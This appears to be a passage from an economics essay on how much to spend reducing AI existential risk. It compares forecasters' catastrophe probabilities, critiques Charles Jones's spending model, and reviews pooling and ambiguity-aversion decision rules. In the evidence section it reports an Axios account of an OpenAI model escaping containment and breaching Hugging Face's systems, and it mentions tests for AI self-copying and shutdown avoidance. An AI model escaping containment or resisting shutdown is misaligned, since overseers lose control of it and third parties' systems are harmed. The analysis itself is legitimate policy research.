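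Among concerned participants, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end. Among sceptics, it rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, leaving the two groups a factor of about 170 apart. The institute had chosen people because they disagreed, and had found the concerned group through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. The gap is therefore much larger than the one between typical experts and typical superforecasters. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

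Here, too, the size of the disagreement depended heavily on the event. The study counted a catastrophe as existential only if humanity died out or suffered a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%, and the ratio between them fell from about 170 to 32. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%.

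The two groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned group). They differed over what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, and thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters had also pointed to the millions of people who live in remote places, whom an AI system would have little reason to hunt down. The concerned group drew an analogy with the arrival of humans, which often drove less intelligent species extinct. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

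Evidence from the next few years may not settle the disagreement. One of the best test questions was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, and at least one relevant case occurred in 2026. In July, according to Axios, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached Hugging Face's systems. The LEAP survey had already closed, so the experts' forecasts do not reflect this incident.

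The tournament's experts and superforecasters therefore still differ by a factor of about six to eight when the event and date are the same, and people at opposite ends of the debate differ by far more. Yet many sceptics in the 2023 study thought their own figures worryingly high, and in the 2022 tournament both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of a hypothetical extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Pindyck's advice to act on any near-existential threat that is "not totally improbable" could therefore appeal to both sides.

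### No agreed central estimate

Climate scientists start from much closer agreement. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 3 °C as its best estimate of climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. The top of each range is about twice the bottom. These ranges describe scientists' joint uncertainty about a physical quantity, so they are not directly comparable with a spread of individual opinions about a probability. The closer climate equivalent of an AI catastrophe forecast is the chance of warming above 10 °C, on which Weitzman's two curves differed widely. But the curves gave the same estimates for moderate warming, which scientists can check against temperature records and atmospheric physics.

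AI forecasters roughly agree about LEAP's smaller harm event. The median forecasts were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, which again differ by at most a factor of two. This agreement does much less to narrow the estimates of catastrophe, because no accepted theory connects an accident that kills 50 people with the death of a tenth of humanity. Even in the earlier illustration, which assumed that a single power law connects them, the forecast for the smaller event had little effect on expected deaths.

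## What a given probability justifies spending

To decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk, policymakers need to know not only the probability of catastrophe but also what survival is worth and how much of the risk their money would remove. The economist Charles Jones (2025) combined these quantities in a short model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* In this model, AI either kills everyone at the end of a fixed period or never does, so the loss has a probability and a size but no tail. The model assumes that society will develop AI, a choice Jones examined separately in 2024.

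### The spending condition

Society has income y, spends x of it on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. Society chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)]βV,

where V is the value of the future if humanity survives and β is a discount factor. At the best level of spending, the last unit costs as much welfare as it is expected to save:

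u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c puts this in terms of s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s/(1 − s) = ε × δ × v.

Here ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and average US consumption of about $56,000 in 2023, v is about 180. Jones set ε at 0.01 and δ at 1%, and treated all three numbers as lower bounds. Their product is 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP, with no weight given to future generations.

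Jones uses a CRRA utility function with risk aversion of 2 and adds a constant, set so that a life is worth 180 years of consumption. Extinction is then a very large but finite loss, much as it would be under the ceiling Pindyck wanted.

For a more exact answer, Jones specified how spending reduces the risk:

δ(x) = δ₀[1 − φ + φe^(−kx)].

The baseline values are:

- The baseline risk, δ₀, is the chance of extinction with no safety spending. It is 1%.
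- The removable share, φ, is the part of the risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. It is one half.
- Effectiveness, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate. It is also one half.
- The period, T, is ten years. With x as a share of income over the whole period, k = −T ln(1 − ξ), or 6.93.
- The value of life is 180 years of consumption today but about 122 in the model. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live has only 30 left when the danger arrives, and the model discounts the future by 1% a year.

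With these values, the best share of GDP to spend satisfies

(1 − s)^(−2) = 4.23e^(−6.93s).

Both sides equal about 1.41 when s is 0.158. Jones therefore recommends spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The recommendation falls to 8.3% of GDP if the baseline risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if it is 2%. At 0.1% it is zero, because even the first dollar costs more than it saves.

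Spending starts to pay when kφδ₀ × 122 exceeds 1. The break-even probability is therefore

δ₀ = 1/(6.93 × 0.5 × 122) = 0.24% over ten years.

Jones also gives a simpler approximation, which replaces 6.93 with ξT = 5 and rounds 122 to 120. The break-even is then 0.33%. Neither formula includes risk aversion, because Jones sets the value of life directly.

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

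The recommended spending fails its own cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade costs about 1.6 years' GDP. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only 0.4 years' GDP when a life is valued at 122 years of consumption.

The mismatch arises because Jones measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten years but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. The model therefore includes the benefits of ten years of safety spending but only one year of its cost. This has the same effect as valuing a life at $100 million instead of $10 million.

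In the baseline case in Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a full year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The units are correct in the paper's introduction, which takes a willingness to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over two decades, giving about 5% of GDP a year.

Counting the cost of all ten years of spending raises the break-even probability tenfold, to 2.4%. At a baseline risk of 1%, the best level of spending is then zero, because the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Jones's other answers still hold, but for risks ten times as high, so 8.3% of GDP is optimal for a 5% risk and 15.8% for a 10% risk. The rough figure of 1.8% becomes the total to spend over the ten years, as a share of one year's GDP.

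The table changes one assumption at a time. The last two columns follow from the spending condition.

| Assumption | Jones's best spending at 1% risk (share of GDP a year) | Break-even risk in Jones's model | Break-even risk with all ten years' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.15% | 1.5% |
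| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.73% | 7.3% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

More effective spending lowers the break-even risk but can also lower the best budget, because removing most of the danger takes less money. Counting one future generation of the same size as the present one has the largest effect in the table. With all costs included, it makes spending about 5% of GDP a year worthwhile at Jones's 1% risk.

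### The break-even risk beside the forecasts

Few forecasts of AI catastrophe cover ten years, and many count disasters that would leave most people alive. The table below converts the main forecasts to ten-year risks. The first five rows give the total risk by the end of 2036, assuming a constant annual risk between 2030 and 2050. The last two rows spread a forecast for 2100 evenly over the intervening decades. Because Jones adds up individual lives, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity counts a tenth as much as extinction.

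| Median forecast | Risk over about a decade | Equivalent risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow AI progress | 0.36% | 0.04–0.36% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.8% | 0.08–0.8% |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress | 2.2% | 0.2–2.2% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, extinction only | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, extinction only | 0.009% | 0.009% |
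| People concerned about AI, 2023 study | 2.8% | Up to 2.8% |
| Sceptics, 2023 study | 0.015% | Up to 0.015% |

The tournament's AI experts gave forecasts above Jones's own break-even of 0.24%, while its superforecasters were far below it. The LEAP experts' main forecast could fall on either side. Including all ten years' costs raises the break-even to 2.4%, which only the concerned group in the table could exceed. Some individuals are well above that, such as Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

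The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers cannot go in the table because the question set no date. Spread over a century, it would be about 0.5% a decade. If the researchers meant the next ten years, it would be 5% for the decade, twice the higher break-even.

These conversions probably understate the risk that matters for the model. Jones's baseline is the risk if society spends nothing on safety, while forecasters presumably expect companies and governments to take some precautions. The concerned group may also expect much of the danger to come early, in which case spreading the risk evenly over time would understate it for the next decade.

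Tail shape affects this comparison only through the ranges for the LEAP experts, where it can change the result by up to a factor of ten. Using the tournament's superforecasters instead of its experts changes the result by a factor of almost 40.

### Acting on the average risk

Most of the inputs were uncertain, so Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The baseline risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, effectiveness from 0% to 99%, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years.

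| Results of the runs | Average best spending | Runs with zero spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation also counts | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Baseline risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The runs have the same accounting problem. If they counted the cost of every year of spending, the best amount to spend would be zero in more than four fifths of the main case's runs. Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the original results and Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on AI risk.

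Even with the costs corrected, the average of the optimal budgets across runs would not be the right budget. Each run calculates the best spending for a planner who already knows the risk, but a real planner has to choose one budget without knowing it. Expected welfare is linear in the baseline risk, as in the earlier example of a single gamble, so a planner unsure only of that risk should choose the budget that is best for the average risk.

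Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend is nothing if the risk is 0% and 23.2% of GDP if it is 2%, which averages 11.6%. But a planner who doesn't know which is true faces an average risk of 1%, for which the best amount is 15.8%, so spending 11.6% would be too little.

A third of the runs give zero, so the money might turn out to have been wasted, as most insurance premiums are. That possibility is not a reason to cut the budget by a third or to do nothing.

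Like the baseline risk, the removable share enters expected welfare linearly, but effectiveness (ξ) does not. If ξ is equally likely to take any value from 0% to 99%, its average is almost the same as Jones's baseline of 50%, but the break-even risk with all costs included falls from 2.4% to 1.7%. This is because the cases in which safety spending works extremely well raise the expected value of the first dollar more than the cases in which it fails reduce it.

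Economists have met the same difficulty in climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) points out that Monte Carlo runs leave the expectation outside the model's optimization and so ignore aversion to uncertainty. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, suggested one way to include it. The planner considers a set of plausible probabilities and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. If the set runs from 0% to 2%, this planner acts as if the risk were 2% and, in Jones's model, spends 23.2% of GDP instead of 15.8%. Because the highest probability in the set determines the budget, the planner needs a good reason for choosing it.

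Lashkari also objected that society makes this decision more than once. It learns about the dangers of AI as it adopts the technology and can adjust both adoption and safety spending in response. A one-period model leaves out the value of waiting for information and the danger that the information will come too late.

### Lives, pandemics and surveys

Jones used the Covid-19 pandemic to make large safety budgets seem less strange. The United States lost about 4% of GDP while people limited their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In an earlier paper, Jones and two colleagues assumed a rate of 0.44% and found that society would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths. Jones did not claim 4% was the right amount, and he acknowledged that the pandemic was short.

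Lashkari thought the comparison with the pandemic was weak because the pandemic's deaths were plainly caused by a virus and its costs were well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what society would be paying for. He considered climate change a possible alternative, though its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete. He estimated that about 0.6% to 1.2% of US spending goes to climate mitigation and prevention, far below what Jones's model recommends for AI.

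Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, observed that people who stayed at home during the pandemic lowered their own risk more than anyone else's, and that a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. By contrast, a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing. She also questioned whether people value humanity's survival as the sum of individual lives, as Jones does in using the $10 million figure. Martin and Pindyck's warning that the measure covers only small changes in risk applies here too.

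Lashkari listed several biases that might affect the AI researchers' survey answers, including overconfidence, the influence of vivid examples and question wording, and a tendency to pull very small or very large probabilities towards the middle. A respondent who believes the risk is 0.1% but writes 1% moves from below Jones's break-even probability to above it. However, Jones's model uses a baseline of 1% rather than the survey's 5% median, and the runs in its main case never go above 2%. Apart from the missing date, the surveys would still support that baseline unless the biases had inflated the median more than fivefold.

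A survey of deaths may also miss some of the danger. Lashkari asked whether mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of economic and political power should count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure those harms, so including them would require another measure.

### What the money would buy

The effectiveness of spending may be the least certain number in the model. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, but offers no evidence for that figure and tries values from 0% to 99%. In the rough calculation, 1% more spending is assumed to lower the risk by 0.01%, whereas at the full model's recommended budget it lowers the risk by 0.275%, more than 27 times as much. Lashkari put question marks beside the 0.01. That figure implies spending about $1,000 per person, compared with nearly $14,000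 in the full model.

He also doubted that society can choose safety spending separately from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies build AI. A rule that delays a dangerous model requires little public spending but may cause large losses of products and research. By his estimate, all AI investment was about 1% of US GDP, so a safety budget of 15.8% of GDP would have been many times larger than all investment in AI.

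Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. He models a company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable AI and safety research. His scenario, which uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development continues at full speed for 18 months. In this model, a regulator can keep a promise to limit the monthly risk and a promise to delay development by no more than a year only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, doing the safety work first and then resuming development would leave an 8% risk.

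A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), estimates what some of this safety would cost. If customers gave up 11.5% of the AI services they would otherwise get during those 18 months, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. That removes between about a third and nearly half of the risk for a fraction of what AI companies sell, whereas Jones's baseline requires an entire year's GDP to remove a quarter. Neither figure comes from measured results, and the gap between them matters at least as much for the budget as the gap between many of the forecasts.

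The case for smaller budgets also depends on how effective the spending is. Jones ends his slides with the view that $100 billion is easy to justify. That is a third of 1% of US GDP, or about $290 per American. At $10 million per life, the spending is justified if it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points, but under the baseline formula it would lower the risk by only 0.0012 points. To justify the budget, the first safety projects would have to be about two and a half times as effective as the formula implies. This is plausible, since a government would presumably fund the most promising work first, but it is an assumption about research and policy that can't be derived from any estimate of the catastrophe probability.

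### A case for a smaller programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from specific measures and their costs instead of a formula for effectiveness. They propose a ten-year US programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biological defences, such as vaccines, protective equipment and monitoring for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance would cost up to $10 billion.

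They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk from the three sources at at least 17% over a century, with AI contributing the most. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years.

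Suppose the programme lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefit as follows:

- Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
- At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today, still well above the cost.

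About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. The benefits would then be more than 20 times the cost, assuming the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

Like Jones, they value lives at standard government rates and conclude that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations do not matter. But their programme costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year and covers three threats, while Jones's average across runs was 8.1% for AI alone.

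The smaller programme passes the test largely because Shulman and Thornley assume a larger effect from spending than Jones does. Their $400 billion is about 1.3% of one year's GDP, and at their lower estimate it cuts the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, or about 5% of the total. Under Jones's baseline formula, the same sum would remove less than 0.5% of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is a judgment, not a measurement. They defend it by imagining 1,000 possible worlds consistent with what we know about ours and arguing that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one, which they regard as a low bar.

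The case for spending on pandemics has firmer evidence behind it. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that severe have struck about once a century, which puts the annual risk at about 1%. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. No similar record supports the AI part of the programme, but it would cost only $10 billion. If each 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth $646 billion, the AI spending pays for itself by lowering the risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% over the decade would have to believe that the money could remove about 15% of that risk, while someone who puts it at 1% would have to believe that it could remove about 0.15%.

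International cooperation would make more expensive measures worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, that is too much for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and all would benefit. Chevalier is less optimistic about getting countries to pay, because some might let rich countries fund the research, or take advantage of any limits those countries placed on their own AI companies.

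Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, where the threat is better understood and NASA has shown it can deflect one. By her rough estimate, the United States spent at most $3 billion to lower the chance of a strike fatal to its population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model would assign after a decade. If governments valued protection from AI at the same rate, the break-even risk with all ten years' costs included would rise from 2.4% to about 24%. She does not think this shows the lower value is right. The public may care less about extinction than the sum of individual lives implies, or it may find very small probabilities hard to judge.

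## Combining estimates that disagree

Jones's model needs one probability of extinction, but policymakers have several. At the end of a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among people concerned about AI and 0.12% among sceptics. A policymaker who cannot tell which group is right can either combine the figures with a pooling rule, a formula for turning several probabilities into one, or use a decision rule that keeps them separate.

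### Three ways to pool

- The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by their number. Here it is (20% + 0.12%)/2, or about 10%.
- The median is the middle estimate, with as many forecasters above it as below. With only two estimates it lies halfway between them, so it is also about 10%.
- The geometric mean of odds uses p/(1 − p) instead of p. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts back to a probability of 1.7%.

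The arithmetic mean is about six times the geometric mean. Pindyck's fat and thin tails differ by the same factor at 10 °C of warming, where they give probabilities of 4.1% and 0.67%. A policymaker who follows his advice to look at probability therefore still has to make a technical choice between the two means, which has as much effect as the choice of tail.

The rule matters less when forecasters' estimates are closer together. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

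Forecasters often disagree widely about AI risk. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds to get a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Later, six forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in a single year within the next decade. They gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of odds to combine these into 9.7%. The median is 13% and the arithmetic mean is 17%, with the two highest answers accounting for 72% of the arithmetic mean.

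One of the forecasters wrote of wavering between 0.2% and 20%. The arithmetic mean of those figures is 10.1% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.2%, so the choice of pooling rule can matter even within one person's opinion. Part of the disagreement was also about what the question covered, which no pooling rule can correct. One forecaster counted wars fought with AI, and another was unsure whether to count them.

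### How the extremes return

If a policymaker gives the concerned group and the sceptics an even chance of being right, the policymaker should use the arithmetic mean of their estimates, because expected utility is linear in the probability of a single catastrophe. For example, a measure might reduce welfare by 5 units but prevent a loss of 100. It has an expected net benefit of 15 units if the risk is 20%, and an expected net loss of 4.88 if the risk is 0.12%. The average is a gain of about 5 units, so the measure is worth adopting. A policymaker who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a risk of 1.7%, would reject it.

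The two groups' forecasts work out at about 2.8% and 0.015% per decade. Pooling them gives 1.4% with the arithmetic mean and 0.2% with the geometric mean of odds. Jones's own break-even risk of 0.24% lies between these pooled figures, so the choice of pooling rule also determines whether any spending is justified under his model. Both are below the 2.4% break-even risk that includes all ten years' costs.

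Almost all of the 10% average comes from the concerned group, so it would barely change if the sceptics lowered their estimate to zero. The table applies the same calculation to the three events that both groups forecast.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Share of arithmetic mean from concerned group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set of bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35% | 35% | 57% |
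| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 16.5% | 6.5% | 97% |
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 1.7% | 99.4% |

The further apart the groups are, the more the alarmed forecasters dominate the arithmetic mean, even if they are a small minority. If one of ten forecasters said 20% and the other nine said 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would be 2.1%, and the one high estimate would account for 95% of it. The median would be 0.12% and the geometric mean of odds would be 0.2%.

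Weitzman found the same effect when he averaged climate experts' curves. A ceiling on losses does not prevent it, because extreme opinions take the place of extreme losses.

Weitzman accepted that consequence for climate policy. He advised leaning towards the fat-tailed model when two models are equally credible and only one has a fat tail. In his 2011 article, he defended this advice by comparing the policymaker to a homeowner with two advisers, one who recommends full fire insurance and one who thinks it unnecessary because so few similar houses burn down. He asked whether the homeowner should simply flip a coin to choose between them.

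Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a draft workshop paper, quotes this passage and works out an example about fire insurance. The insurance costs $200 a year and would pay $500,000 after a fire. The owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the right adviser is the one who puts the annual risk of fire at 1 in 10,000, and a 40% chance that it is the one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. The weighted average risk is 0.046%, which makes the insurance worth $230 a year, so the owner should buy it. The insurance would be worth only $50 using the more likely adviser's estimate, or about $126 using a weighted geometric mean of the two, and in either case the owner would go without it.

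Rendall calls this reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite bliss makes it rational to try to believe in God. Critics of Pascal reply that every action has some chance of leading to an infinite reward, so the argument supports every action equally. Rendall thinks that precaution against catastrophe escapes this objection because the loss of humanity would be enormous but finite, so probabilities still count. Because they count, Weitzman's conclusion holds only "other things being equal", and the average can favour the calmer adviser if the precaution is expensive or dangerous enough.

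### Accuracy, shared evidence and exaggeration

The best argument for the geometric mean of odds is its track record. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) compared pooling rules on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 people, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also did best on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better) was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the arithmetic mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts lowered the geometric mean's score to 0.116, a bigger improvement than switching between any of these rules.

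This evidence comes from questions with known answers, and it is a weak guide to events as rare and harmful as extinction. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and a forecast of 1.7% gets 0.0003. The difference is tiny, but the two forecasts can lead to opposite spending decisions.

Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the policymaker pools the estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a dangerous incident is four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. If one occurs, both groups should multiply their odds by four, which raises 20% to 50% and 0.12% to 0.48%. The geometric mean of odds becomes 6.5% in either order. The arithmetic mean becomes 31% if the policymaker pools first and 25% if the groups update first. But the discrepancy disappears if the policymaker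 also gives more weight to the concerned group, which had thought such an incident more likely. Its weight should rise from 50% to 61%, and the mean is then 31% either way.

No pooling rule works well when it is unclear how much evidence the forecasters share. If two people both start at 1% and reach 10% after studying the subject, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. The combined probability should be 10% if they read the same material, but 55% if their evidence was independent, because the original odds are then multiplied by 121. All three rules give 10% in both cases.

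Some forecasters correct for unshared evidence by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. One proposed exponent, 1.73, turns the pooled estimate of 1.7% for AI into 0.09%, lower than even the sceptics' estimate. There is little reason to apply this correction to the 2023 study, because its participants had already shared most of their evidence.

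Forecasters can also exaggerate to influence policy. If ten people believe the risk is 1% and one of them claims 100%, the arithmetic mean rises to 10.9% while the median stays at 1%. The geometric mean of odds is more vulnerable to understatement. If one of the ten instead claims one in a billion, the geometric mean falls from 1% to 0.2%, while the arithmetic mean falls only to 0.9%.

A single forecast of exactly zero reduces the geometric mean of odds to zero, whatever the other forecasts are. Seven people in the 2022 tournament gave zero for extinction by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists public estimates by five well-known researchers: 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. If "almost 100%" means 99%, the arithmetic mean is 60%, the median is 50% and the geometric mean of odds is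 0%. Samotsvety's method of dropping one answer at each end gives 82%. If LeCun had said one in 10,000 instead of zero, the geometric mean would be 50%, and at one in a billion it would be 9%. These five researchers are not a sample of expert opinion, but the example shows how much the result can depend on how a single zero is treated.

The median handles zeros and exaggeration well because it doesn't depend on how far answers are from the middle, but this is also a weakness when the decision is about catastrophe. If 51 people out of 100 say 1%, the median is 1% whether the other 49 say 2% or 90%. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Policymakers who use published medians in an expected-utility calculation may be using too low a figure if they think each respondent is equally likely to be right.

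The arithmetic mean has the strongest case for a one-off spending decision, but equal weights need their own justification. The two groups in the 2023 study were the same size because the institute recruited them that way. A policymaker might give more weight to the sceptics' forecasting records or to the concerned group's expertise. A weighted average equals the geometric mean of 1.7% when the concerned group has 8% of the weight. Anyone who prefers the geometric mean for this decision is in effect giving that group about a one-in-twelve chance of being right, and can defend or revise that judgment directly.

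Some decisions require a different average. Suppose two experts put the annual risk of extinction at 1% and 0.01%, and a policymaker wants to know how long humanity can expect to survive. At those rates, the expected survival time is 100 years or 10,000 years, which averages to 5,050. An annual risk of about 0.02% gives the same expected time, and it is far below the arithmetic mean of the two risks, 0.5%.

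### Deciding without a single probability

Many people would rather bet on a coin they know is fair than on one with an unknown bias, even when they have no reason to favour either side of the second coin. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Some regard it as a mistake, while others think it can be rational when information is poor. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, think reasonable people can disagree about this, and they review several rules for making decisions without an agreed probability.

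A simple example shows how the rules differ. Suppose an AI catastrophe would reduce welfare by 100 units. Society can proceed without restrictions, give up 2 units to restrict AI and halve the risk, or give up 10 units to halt development and eliminate the risk. The table gives the expected loss of welfare, including the units given up for the policy.

| | Proceed | Restrict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
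| If the risk is 20% | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| If the risk is 0.12% | 0.12 | 2.06 | 10 |
| With the arithmetic mean, 10% | 10.06 | 7.03 | 10 |
| With the geometric mean of odds, 1.7% | 1.70 | 2.85 | 10 |

A policymaker who minimizes the expected loss would restrict AI under the arithmetic mean and proceed under the geometric one. The other rules work as follows:

- **Maximin** means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. The worst losses are 100 for proceeding, 102 for restricting and 10 for halting, so the policymaker halts. Restricting comes last because it costs something and still leaves catastrophe possible.
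- **A weighted mixture** gives a weight α to each policy's worst case and the rest to its best case. If the policymaker applies it to the expected losses at 20% and 0.12%, proceeding is best when α is below about 0.2, halting is best above 0.8, and restricting is best in between.
- **Maxmin expected utility** is the worst-plausible-probability rule that Lashkari suggested for Jones's model. With 20% as the highest probability, the policymaker halts.
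- **Minimax regret** compares each policy with the one that would have been best. Proceeding could turn out 10 units worse than the best choice, halting 9.88 units worse and restricting only 2, so the policymaker restricts.
- **Smooth ambiguity aversion** weights each forecast by its credibility but counts large expected losses more than proportionally. With equal weights, a policymaker who averages the squares of the expected losses restricts AI. One who averages their fourth powers halts.

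Exaggerated estimates can distort maxmin expected utility even more than the arithmetic mean. If the set includes Yudkowsky's estimate, the policymaker acts as if catastrophe were almost certain. Smooth ambiguity aversion avoids this by giving implausible forecasts little weight. As with the arithmetic mean, someone has to choose those weights, but they also have to decide how much ambiguity aversion is appropriate.

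Heal and Millner report that in climate models, more ambiguity aversion can raise or lower the best level of emissions cuts, depending on whether cuts achieve most in the scenarios where the outlook is worst. It could likewise raise or lower the best level of spending on AI safety. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 units and safety research costs 1. Pessimists put the risk at 20% and think the research is useless, while optimists put it at 4% and think the research would eliminate it. With equal weights, the research lowers the average expected loss from 12 to 11. But it raises the worst expected loss from 20 to 21, so a policymaker who looks only at the worst case would not fund it.

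A cautious policy can also be temporary. Heal and Millner describe a study by Woodward and Bishop that applied maximin to Nordhaus's climate model with two scenarios, one catastrophic and one moderate. The best plan was to prepare for the catastrophic scenario and change course in 2085 if the moderate one proved correct. A similar plan for AI would need evidence showing which group was right, which may not arrive within the next few years.

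### When restricting AI is also dangerous

Maximin favors halting AI in the example only because halting is assumed to be safe. But a halt might leave humanity without an AI-designed treatment for a deadly pandemic, or allow a less careful developer to take the lead. If either could add 100 units of loss, the worst loss from halting becomes 110, so adding one remote possibility switches the maximin choice to proceeding. Rendall discusses a similar objection to climate policy, in which emissions cuts cause a worldwide depression, militarist governments come to power and nuclear war follows.

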